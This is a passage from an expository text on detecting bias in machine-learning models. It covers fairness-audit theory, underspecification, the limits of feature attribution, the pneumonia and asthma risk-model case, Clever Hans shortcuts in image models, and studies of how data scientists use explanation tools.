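Suppose a model accepts half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them. The violation is the group's share of applicants times the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, which here is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A group that makes up half of applicants and has an acceptance rate one percentage point away from the overall rate has the same violation, 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. An auditor who uses this measure and accepts the small gap in the large group must therefore also accept the total exclusion of the small group.

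In exchange, the auditor needs far less data, because the number of cases required grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes instead of the number of groups. The main obstacle becomes computation. A computer can work through a million combinations quickly, but 60 attributes would give about a billion billion.

Their main theorem shows that auditing a model for unfairly treated groups is essentially the same problem as a well-studied kind of machine learning. Suppose an auditor treats the model's decisions as labels and tries to predict them from attributes such as age and sex. If the model accepts some group unusually often, membership of that group helps to predict the model's decisions. Conversely, any simple rule that predicts the decisions better than guessing picks out a group with an unusual acceptance rate.

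Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard but unproven assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can find the fairness violations in every dataset. This holds even for groups defined by a short list of conditions, such as "female, over 60 and self-employed".

The theorem concerns the worst case, and real datasets may be much easier. Programmers routinely train models on problems that are intractable in theory, and an auditor can use any learning method that succeeds on a particular dataset to audit models on it. Kearns and colleagues audited models this way, using simple regression on crime data with 18 protected attributes, and used the results to train models with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large collection of groups. But when such a search finds nothing, it may have missed a group the model treats differently. The search also covers only the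 attributes the auditor supplies, so if nobody lists the hour of application, it won't test for it directly.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) introduces the unfairness tree, a practical method for finding groups of patients for whom a medical risk model performs differently. It needs each patient's predicted risk, outcome and recorded characteristics, but no list of suspected groups. For each characteristic, such as age, the program sorts the patients and compares the running totals of actual deaths and predicted risk. If the totals diverge more than they would in randomly shuffled data, the program splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of divergence, at the point where the totals are furthest apart. It then repeats the process within each part.

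In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tree reported a problem in 4.8% of runs when the risk model had none, close to the intended 5%. It detected strong errors in 94% of runs. It identified the characteristics responsible about 92% of the time when the errors were large, but only 6% of the time when they were small.

The researchers then applied it to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from 30,510 patients in a 1990s trial. All six had similar overall scores, with AUCs of about 0.78 to 0.82, but the trees revealed groups for which the predicted risks were too high or too low. One model underestimated the risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who took a long time to get relief and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. Most of the groups combined three or more characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time could easily have missed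 them.

Neher and Wolfson caution that such gaps are not necessarily unfair, and that their sizes are exploratory estimates. The method considers one characteristic at a time when choosing a split, so it would have no basis for a first split if a model's errors cancelled out exactly, as the acceptance rates do in the table of men and women. The simulations did not test this case, because at least one characteristic also had an effect by itself in every simulated bias.

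### Why a test can reward a bias

The calculations so far assume that the labels are right and that the test data resemble the cases the model will be used on. In the experiment with stars and moons, the test data shared the misleading pattern in the training data, so the test could not reveal it. A model that uses such a pattern can also score higher on a test than one that does not.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a neural network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions that they judged cancerous, sometimes using information that was not in the photograph. The ink therefore helped to predict the label, and the best possible score required using it:

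lowest possible error using image and ink ≤ lowest possible error using image alone

The inequality holds because a model with access to the ink can always ignore it. If the ink improves the best guess for even some images, ignoring it lowers accuracy. But the software is supposed to help make the diagnosis, so in use it would be given images of lesions that no doctor had marked yet.

Medical records raise the same problem, because past treatment affects which patients survive. Caruana told Microsoft Research that correcting the errors a model has learned from such records lowers its test score, although he would expect the corrected model to be more accurate and safer with real patients. A developer who chooses between the two versions by test score will therefore choose the uncorrected one.

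Test data from another source can expose this kind of bias even if nobody suspected it. If a second hospital never marks lesions with ink, the skin cancer network's accuracy should drop there, which would prompt someone to ask why. But if the second hospital's doctors also mark lesions, the bias will raise the test score again.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

D'Amour and colleagues found that two models trained in the same way often have different defects, so misleading patterns in the data are not the whole problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source.

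They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows at a rate that depends on how fast the disease spreads (β) and how many days people stay infectious (D):

growth rate = β − 1/D

Suppose that infections are growing at a rate of 0.2 a day. The early data fit β = 0.3 and D = 10 just as well as β = 0.7 and D = 2, since both give this rate. But under the standard equations, the infected share of the population peaks at about 30% in the ten-day case and under 5% in the two-day case. Someone would have to measure how long patients stay infectious to find out which is right, because more early data of the same kind would fit both.

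Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers, so test data leave far more about them undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. All scored close to 75.9% on the usual test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated versions of the same images the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

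They call tests like the pixelated images stress tests, because each one checks a specific property that the usual test does not. Ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a network for diagnosing skin conditions varied in their accuracy on different skin types, although the evidence was weaker. For one skin type the variation was larger than chance would easily explain, but the researchers describe the result as exploratory.

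The copies can also differ in social bias. The researchers trained the language model BERT five times from scratch, then adapted each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting models' ratings all had correlations of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. For many professions, the researchers then tested whether each model rated a sentence about, for example, a doctor as closer to the same sentence about a woman or about a man. They compared the results with the share of workers in each profession who were women. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, so an arbitrary choice of seed strongly affected how closely a model followed gender stereotypes.

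An audit of one trained model therefore may not apply to the next version, even if the developer changes only the random seed. Underspecification also means that developers may be able to remove a bias without losing accuracy, since some equally accurate models may not have it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour that an application requires, so someone must first specify that behaviour.

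Comparing retrained copies of a model can warn of a problem even when no one has a specific bias in mind. In the image experiment, pairs of copies disagreed on 25% of the ordinary test images in a selection of categories, and on 51% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Such disagreement shows that the training data did not fully determine what the model learned. But the comparison will not reveal a bias that all the copies share, as they probably would in the case of surgical ink.

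### What feature attributions leave open

Like overall scores, explanations can fail to show what a model relies on. One common kind, feature attribution, gives each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some common questions these numbers may be no better than guessing. The result applies to a class of methods that includes the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

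- **Completeness** means that the numbers for all the features add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over a set of baseline cases, such as the training data.
- **Linearity** means that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get if it were alone.

Both sound desirable, but completeness ties the explanation of one case to the model's behaviour on very different ones. Suppose that applications arrive evenly over 24 hours and that the hour is a model's only feature. Model A gives every applicant a 50% chance of approval. Model B gives 60% from 4 am to 8 pm, 50% from 8 pm to midnight, and 10% from midnight to 4 am. Its average is also 50%:

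(16 × 60% + 4 × 50% + 4 × 10%) / 24 = 50%

For someone who applies at 11.30 pm, both models give 50%, which is also each model's average. By completeness, the attribution for the hour must therefore be zero in both. Under Model B, applying an hour later would have cut the applicant's chance to 10%, yet a reader of the attribution would conclude that the hour did not matter.

The general theorem covers models with any number of features. Suppose someone uses the attributions for one case to decide between two accounts of how the model responds to small changes in a feature, for example that it reacts to a hospital's watermark on an X-ray or that it does not. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any rule the person might use,

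guaranteed rate of correct alarms ≤ guaranteed limit on false alarms

A coin toss does as well as any rule that uses attributions to infer which of two ways a model responds to a feature. The proof constructs two models that respond differently but have identical attributions, so no such rule can tell them apart.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the range of small changes in question, which it usually does. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further away, as neural networks of reasonable size are. "Guaranteed" means that the rule has to work for every model of that type, so the theorem leaves open whether attributions work on the models people actually train.

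Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, five with tabular data and three with images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they too were close to guessing on images. Finding out whether people can use attributions to detect a bias in practice requires separate experiments with users.

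The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which attributions are reliable, or to small enough changes, for which the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes at a point, gives the right answer. It also covers only attributions for a single case. In the example above, someone who looked at Model B's attributions for many applicants would see strongly negative numbers for those who applied after midnight.

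A tester can also change the feature and rerun the model, without using attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether it reacts to ten pixels where a watermark appears. This test would catch over 90% of the models that do, with no false alarms. That many runs is practical for a computer, but the tester has to suspect those ten pixels first.

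In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different limit, on rankings of features by overall importance. When two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, equally good models can rely mainly on either one. A ranking that describes each model correctly will then change when the developer retrains the model with a new seed, and a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about some of the models. No ranking can therefore be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (ordering every pair of features) all at once. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

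This matters for finding proxies because, if a postcode and a permitted feature carry nearly the same information, an auditor who blames whichever one ranks higher could reach the opposite conclusion after retraining. Under the theorem, an auditor can still describe one particular model correctly or report that two features are tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves such features tied.

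### When a test finds nothing

Researchers can also look for bias in a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict an attribute, such as the gender of the person in a sentence, from those numbers. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows that the result depends heavily on the test sentences. The same probe on the same model can have an AUC of 1.0 when every sentence states a gender, 0.70 when about three in ten do, and 0.55 in a sample of 100 sentences where even fewer do. With so few sentences, 0.55 is too close to 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing, to show that the probe detected anything.

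They derive a formula for the best AUC that any probe could achieve. When the model represents the two groups very differently, as it did in all six models they tested, the formula reduces to

best AUC ≈ ½ + α(2 − α)/2

where α is the share of texts that mention the attribute. If 30% do, the limit is about 0.76, and if 5% do, it is about 0.55. More powerful probes cannot exceed the limit under the formula's assumptions, because sentences that never mention the attribute contain nothing for a probe to find.

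A tester can use this to calculate how many texts an audit needs. At 5% significance and 80% power, the formulas give about 870 held-out texts when 5% mention the attribute and about 21,000 when 1% do. If an audit uses fewer and finds nothing, Hai and Li recommend calling the audit "underpowered" rather than the model unbiased. The same caution applies when a comparison of loan applicants has 200 people in each group and finds no five-point gap.

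The limit depends on the mix of texts, so a tester can avoid it by writing sentences that all mention the attribute. These sentences make detection easy, but an AUC of 1.0 on them does not measure how often the attribute comes up in ordinary use. It also does not show that the model treats anyone differently, since even choosing the right pronoun can require representing a person's gender.

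## Case reports: what was found when models were opened

Mathematics can show that an accurate model might contain a harmful pattern, but finding out whether a particular model does requires looking inside it. The best-known case began in the mid-1990s, when researchers studying the cost of health care tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

### Why researchers withheld the most accurate model

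The project aimed to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for them, safer. The researchers trained several kinds of model on past patients' records, and neural networks were the most accurate. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear model. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients.

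They did so because a colleague's rule-learning program had produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing, so they notice symptoms early, and they usually already have a doctor. Hospitals treated them as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana told Microsoft Research that, as a result, the asthma patients had almost half the other patients' chance of dying.

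The rule was dangerous because asthma patients' low risk depended on the care that the model would help to ration. A hospital that followed the prediction might send these patients home without the treatment that had kept such patients alive. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that the same prediction would be correct for an insurer estimating next year's costs, since the insurer does not decide who gets treated. So nobody could tell that the rule was a mistake without knowing what the model was for.

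The researchers could have removed the asthma pattern from the neural network by deleting the asthma feature, retraining without the asthma patients, or changing those patients' labels. These repairs did not address Caruana's main worry, which was the errors he didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to send them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

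Caruana assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern from the shared records, but the published accounts do not describe any test of this. The researchers withheld the network because they could not rule out other errors, not because they had found one in it.

### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's other dataset, which had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They trained a GAM that also included some pairs of features, a type of model known as a GA2M:

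log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death. The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of features, which a reader can view as a heat map. Training fits the single-feature curves first and then selects pairs that explain the remaining errors. The pneumonia model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so it had 56 terms.

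Pairs of features are useful when the effect of one feature depends on another. The risk of death rose with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest. A single age curve cannot represent both patterns, so the model needs a term for age and cancer together.

The age curve shows how to read the other curves. The horizontal axis is the patient's age, and the vertical axis is the amount that age adds to the log odds. The curve is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. It also jumps slightly at 67, which may reflect retirement or a change of health insurance, and drops above 100, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to having too few patients that old.

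To make a prediction, a reader adds up the values. With a death rate of about 10%, the baseline is −2.20. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. For an 86-year-old with such a fever, if all the other terms are zero:

log odds = −2.20 + 0.35 + 1.00 = −0.85

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^0.85) ≈ 30%

For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the total is −1.47 and the probability is about 19%.

The asthma pattern enters the sum in the same way. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model on the same records and found that asthma reduced the odds of death by 20% after allowing for the other recorded risk factors. That is −0.22 on the log-odds scale, which lowers the 86-year-old's predicted risk from 30% to about 26%.

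### What the curves revealed

Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of several models on two tasks, predicting pneumonia deaths and predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct each other's errors) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
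| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The intelligible models did about as well as the black boxes or slightly better. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but Caruana has said the new model is as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

Caruana checked the asthma term first, and it was negative, as he expected. But the model had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. In later accounts, Caruana adds heart disease, which he told Microsoft Research looked even more protective than asthma. He explains this in a similar way, saying that someone who had a heart attack a year ago and wakes up with a strange feeling in the chest will be in an emergency room within the hour.

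These findings support his original worry, because the rule learner had not revealed them. He believes the old neural network had learned the same patterns, although he is again inferring this from the shared data. The 2015 paper presents the treatment explanation as a suspicion that needs further investigation.

Reading the curves also exposed a flaw in the records. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, so the researchers looked into it and found no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database had apparently coded everyone in that range as zero, along with patients whose heart rate nobody had measured. These two groups made up 91% of the patients.

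The readmission model was harder to understand, with 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues examined only three patients and the six terms that raised each one's risk the most. For large models they suggest sorting the terms by importance, but a bias that affects few patients could rank low if the terms are sorted by average importance. Sorting by the largest effect on any single patient, which they also mention, would make such a bias easier to find.

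### Editing a curve

A doctor who judges the asthma term unsafe can set it to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without changing the other curves. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not shift the overall level of the risk scores.

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises developers to keep suspicious features during training, "let model become as biased as it can be", and edit the model afterwards. If they delete the asthma column before training, the model can learn part of the asthma effect from a proxy such as wheezing, where a reader is less likely to recognise it.

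Editing the model does not reveal how high the risk would be without treatment. Caruana explained the difficulty to the North Carolina Medical Journal with the example of a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition. Its records contain no untreated patients, so no model can learn from them what happens without aspirin. A doctor who redraws the asthma term replaces a misleading estimate with a medical judgement, and the model's predictions for patients with asthma then depend on how good that judgement is.

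### Jumps at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues found that treatment produces recognisable patterns in risk curves. A patient's underlying risk should change smoothly as a blood test result gets worse, but doctors often start treatment at a round number. If the treatment works, the observed risk can drop suddenly at that number, or rise to a peak and then fall as patients become sicker.

In the pneumonia data, the risk of death jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. The risk was lower for patients with more than 5 mg/dL of creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The researchers then studied three datasets spanning decades of intensive care at one hospital. In all three, patients with blood sodium above 155 had a lower risk of death than patients at 145, although 155 is much further from the healthy range. A program that used these predictions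 to prioritize patients could divert care from those who need it most.

They also automated the search. One test checks whether a curve fits the patients' outcomes better with its jump or with a straight line in its place. Another looks for places where a rising curve starts to fall. These tests can cover every curve in a model, so nobody has to suspect a particular measurement in advance. But someone had to decide which shapes were suspicious, and the tests can't check a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, because it has no curve.

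A jump in a curve can also come from the training method. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), Chang, Tan and colleagues, including Lengerich and Caruana, replaced the outcomes in a real medical dataset with simulated ones for which the true blood-pressure curve was smooth. GAMs built from decision trees still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Lengerich and colleagues use GAMs of this kind, so their treatment records are important supporting evidence. For example, use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6, and the risk of death was highest between 3 and 5. Lengerich and colleagues caution that only prospective studies could establish that the thresholds cause the pattern.

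### Shortcuts found in image models

An image classifier has no age curve to read, so researchers have relied on post hoc explanations. They often call what they find a "Clever Hans" effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans, a horse, seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's facial expressions, and could not answer when he could not see a face.

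The standard example in machine learning is a horse detector. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of the image and gives the summary to a linear model. They detected horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

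The researchers explained individual decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from the model's output through its calculations, dividing the output among the pixels. A heatmap shows which pixels received the largest shares. For the neural network, the heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, it highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Nobody had reported the tag, although the collection had been in use for almost a decade.

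Bilodeau and colleagues proved that feature attributions can mislead, so the heatmap alone would not be convincing evidence that the classifier depended on the tag. The researchers used the heatmap to decide what to test, then confirmed the dependence by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it detected a horse.

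Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this is partly because it had already been trained on a larger and more varied collection of images. However, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a different deep network, trained on the same photographs, whose heatmap for a horse image highlighted the tag.

Looking at heatmaps one by one can also miss a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues went through heatmaps for all 20 object categories by hand, then used a program that groups similar heatmaps. Only with the program did they find that their neural network was recognising some aeroplanes by the edges of the picture. The network needed square images, so the developers had filled in the borders by repeating the outermost pixels, which around an aeroplane are usually plain blue sky. Changing how they filled in the borders strongly affected the network's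 output.

Another widely cited example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues, who described it in 2016, had deliberately trained it to make this mistake to see whether explanations would help people notice, so the flaw was not a discovery. Experiments with planted flaws are a better test when the people searching do not know what to look for.

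### Shortcuts that other models inherit

Developers often build on a model that someone else trained on a huge collection of unlabelled data. If that model relies on a shortcut, every system built on it may too. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024; final version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, 2025).

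A detector for COVID-19 in chest X-rays was built using PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. Its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over patients with and without the disease. The X-rays came from two sources. The detector made no errors on images from the US National Institutes of Health, none of which showed COVID-19. In the other collection, which mixed images from many places, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without the disease. The test set had only 25 such images, so the exact rate is uncertain.

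To find out why, the researchers used a version of relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two images as similar. They found that PubMedCLIP was matching X-rays of COVID-19 patients partly by the text printed on them. Unlike a comparison of error rates between sources, this analysis did not require knowing where each image came from.

General-purpose image models had similar problems. CLIP, the model on which PubMedCLIP is based, matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every picture in a test of eight kinds of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the internal features that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo returned to 85.0%. Two other models ignored the logo but matched pictures of fish by the people holding them.

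Kauffmann and colleagues also tested a simple detector of manufacturing defects. It missed 4% of defective products at first, but 26% after they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs. The detector had been relying on fine-grained noise that the better method removed. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every detector it examined sometimes used the wrong parts of an image.

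### Rudin's case for intelligible models

Because of the weaknesses of post hoc explanation, Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision, such as one about bail or medical treatment, if an intelligible model performs equally well. She expects that such a model will often exist, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, some are likely to be simple. She also argues that intelligibility can improve accuracy, because people who can read a model find mistakes in their data and correct them. The heart-rate curve shows how reading a model can expose such a mistake.

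Comparisons of accuracy mostly support her, at least for tabular data, where each column has its own meaning. Chang and colleagues tested GAMs against two black-box methods on ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. The best GAM and the better black box both had an average AUC of 86.6%. But on one intensive care dataset, a random forest predicted deaths with an AUC of 86.0%, compared with 83.5% for the best GAM. Pairwise terms, which the GAMs in this comparison lacked, might have narrowed the gap.

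The largest recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested only intelligible methods, running 16 of them on 216 datasets. Some methods were consistently better than others at predicting a number. For sorting cases into two classes, such as loan applications to approve or reject, the best method varied between datasets, and the properties of the data did not reliably predict which it would be. A developer who follows Rudin's advice may therefore have to try several methods before concluding that no intelligible model is good enough.

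Images and text are a more serious difficulty. Caruana claims only for tabular data that developers no longer have to trade accuracy for intelligibility. The same pixel may show a horse's ear in one photograph and sky in the next, so a curve for that pixel would be useless. The effect of a word likewise depends on the words around it. Rudin describes image networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples, and people can see the comparison. But the X-ray case shows that a model can rate two images as similar for the wrong reason.

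### Equally accurate models that tell different stories

Even for tabular data, reading one intelligible model can give a false impression of the data. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of GAM to predict reoffending from the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. Three had nearly the same AUC, between 74.2% and 74.5%, but one showed almost no effect of race while the other two showed a clear effect. As the length of a defendant's stay in custody increased, the predicted risk stayed flat in one model and rose steeply in another.

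The model that showed almost no effect of race used a training method that always picks the most informative feature next. If other features already carry most of the information about race, such a method is unlikely to pick race itself. The flat curve accurately shows that the model hardly uses the race column, but race may still affect its predictions through a proxy.

Chang and colleagues compared this model with a close relative that gives every feature a turn during training. The first model's prediction error was only 0.5% higher overall, but it was 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants. With so few people, this is weak evidence by itself. In a larger dataset for predicting income, the same method's error was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". They therefore recommend methods that spread their predictions over many features when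 the aim is to find bias. This goes against the usual preference for the shortest model and gives the reader more curves to check.

### What goes unreported

Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong" for its intended use. The claim is plausible, because he has seen many such models and because treatment distorts medical records. But published cases cannot show how often people who inspect a model find what is wrong with it. Researchers write a paper when they find that a model relies on a copyright tag or treats asthma as protective. Someone who reads 50 curves, misses the bias and puts the model into use may never learn of the mistake, and so has nothing to report.

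The people in these cases were also unusually well prepared. Caruana had known about the asthma pattern for two decades before he opened the new model, and doctors had already explained to him how good treatment can make a dangerous condition look safe. Lapuschkin and colleagues were experts in the method they used, and they still missed the aeroplane shortcut when they checked by hand. Most models are read by people with less expertise, and even data scientists often have trouble reading GAM plots. A reader without medical knowledge could mistake the low risk of patients with chest pain for a discovery about pneumonia.

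## Studies of practitioners: why they do not know what to look for

Researchers have watched data scientists use explanation tools and asked how their teams discover biases. Most of these studies rely on self-reports, so they cannot measure how many biases everyone missed. In one study, the researchers planted the faults themselves, so they could count how many the participants missed.

### Eleven data scientists and six seeded problems

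Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often met in their work. They then built six of these into a task for 11 data scientists. Each participant received US census records from 1994 and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants had a GAM and could read its curves directly. The other five had a black-box model made of decision trees and plots from the feature attribution method SHAP. Both models were about 90% accurate.

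Everyone got a printed tutorial and time to explore, then answered ten questions. Six of the questions pointed at the seeded problems:

| Problem | What the researchers did | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work on current data after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to debug from | Asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |
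| Missing values | Replaced age with 38, the average, for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicated categories | Used three labels for the same job type: "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 of 11 |

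Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any wish for more testing, but the average participant found fewer than three of the six problems. The questions nearly gave away the two that most participants found, since asking whether a model from 1994 still works suggests that it doesn't. To find the other four, participants had to notice something odd in the data or plots, and they did so in 11 of 44 possible cases.

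Of the faults the researchers put in the data, the missing ages are the closest to a hidden bias. Filling gaps with the average is common practice, but the researchers did it only for high earners, so the models learned that being 38 makes a high income more likely. The plots showed a spike at 38 and one question asked about age and income, yet seven of the 11 participants did not identify the problem. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. Another compared average ages in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. Because the fault was in the data itself, this check could only confirm that the pattern was there.

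Participants were confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Several trusted the tools because they were popular. One admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that the developers had a reason for showing them. But two people made little use of the tools because the plots explained less than they had hoped.

Eleven people are too few to give a reliable failure rate. But their task was easier than searching for an unknown bias, because each question directed them to the right part of the data, whereas in ordinary work nobody tells a data scientist to look at a particular feature such as age.

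### Plots that made no sense

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real plots. The others saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names, so that the least important features appeared to matter most.

People who saw the scrambled plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they took in some of the content. But they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and they rated the model no less ready for deployment. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated it favourably for deployment. Most relied on intuition from past projects instead of studying the explanations. Others made up stories to fit the plots. One person, looking at a genuine SHAP plot, thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed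 people because they are more likely to inherit.

Few participants knew what the plots measured. They were asked what the score on the axis of each kind of plot represented. Only 5.6% described it accurately for explanations of a single prediction, and 1.9% for plots of a single feature. About half did not understand it at all, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction or the correct label. This is a demanding test, since someone can notice a spike without being able to define the units. People who used the GAM answered more factual questions about the plots correctly than those who used SHAP, and found the task less tiring.

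Some participants also expected the tools to check for social biases automatically, which neither tool does. People who expect this have less reason to look for biases themselves.

People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. These links come from exploratory analyses and had many exceptions. For example, one participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience looked at scrambled plots and saw no warning signs.

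### Experts and novices

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at experience by comparing 12 experts with 11 novices, sorted mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge. Each participant thought aloud while exploring Titanic passenger records using SHAP plots, then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and about a model that predicted who survived.

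The experts started from the purpose of the data, formed hypotheses and used SHAP to check them, though they often preferred to write their own code. The novices started from the plots and tended to treat them as the truth. Two novices reached opposite conclusions about whether men or women were more likely to survive.

Caution led several experts to blame SHAP, and trust it less, when they noticed signs that unusual data points might be biasing the model. Only two correctly recognized that the faults were in the data and model, not in the tool that had revealed them. An expert can therefore see a sign of bias and dismiss it as a defect in the explanation.

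Novices scored 80.9% on the questions and experts 74.2%, a gap of two-thirds of a question. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 16.4 and 17.3 points, which gives

standard error of the gap ≈ √(16.4²/11 + 17.3²/12) ≈ 7.0 points

The 6.7-point gap is smaller than one standard error. Even if experts and novices were equally good on average, groups this small would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. A study would need about 100 people in each group to detect such a gap at 5% significance and 80% power.

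Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference to working style, because novices studied every plot and experts skimmed. That may be right, but the scores cannot establish it, and in the larger survey by Kaur and colleagues the more experienced people read plots better. Sessions with 23 people aged 21 to 30 can show that these habits exist and what they look like, but not which group would find more biases, since none of the tasks involved a planted fault.

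### How teams learn about biases

Product teams have more time than participants in an experiment, and they know their own systems. Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed a broader group of 267. The interviewees worked on products such as image captioning, web search, chatbots and tutoring software.

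Several teams held meetings where everyone tried to imagine what could go wrong, so that they could test for it. This sometimes worked. A developer of captioning software said a carefully designed test set had revealed that the program often labelled female doctors as nurses.

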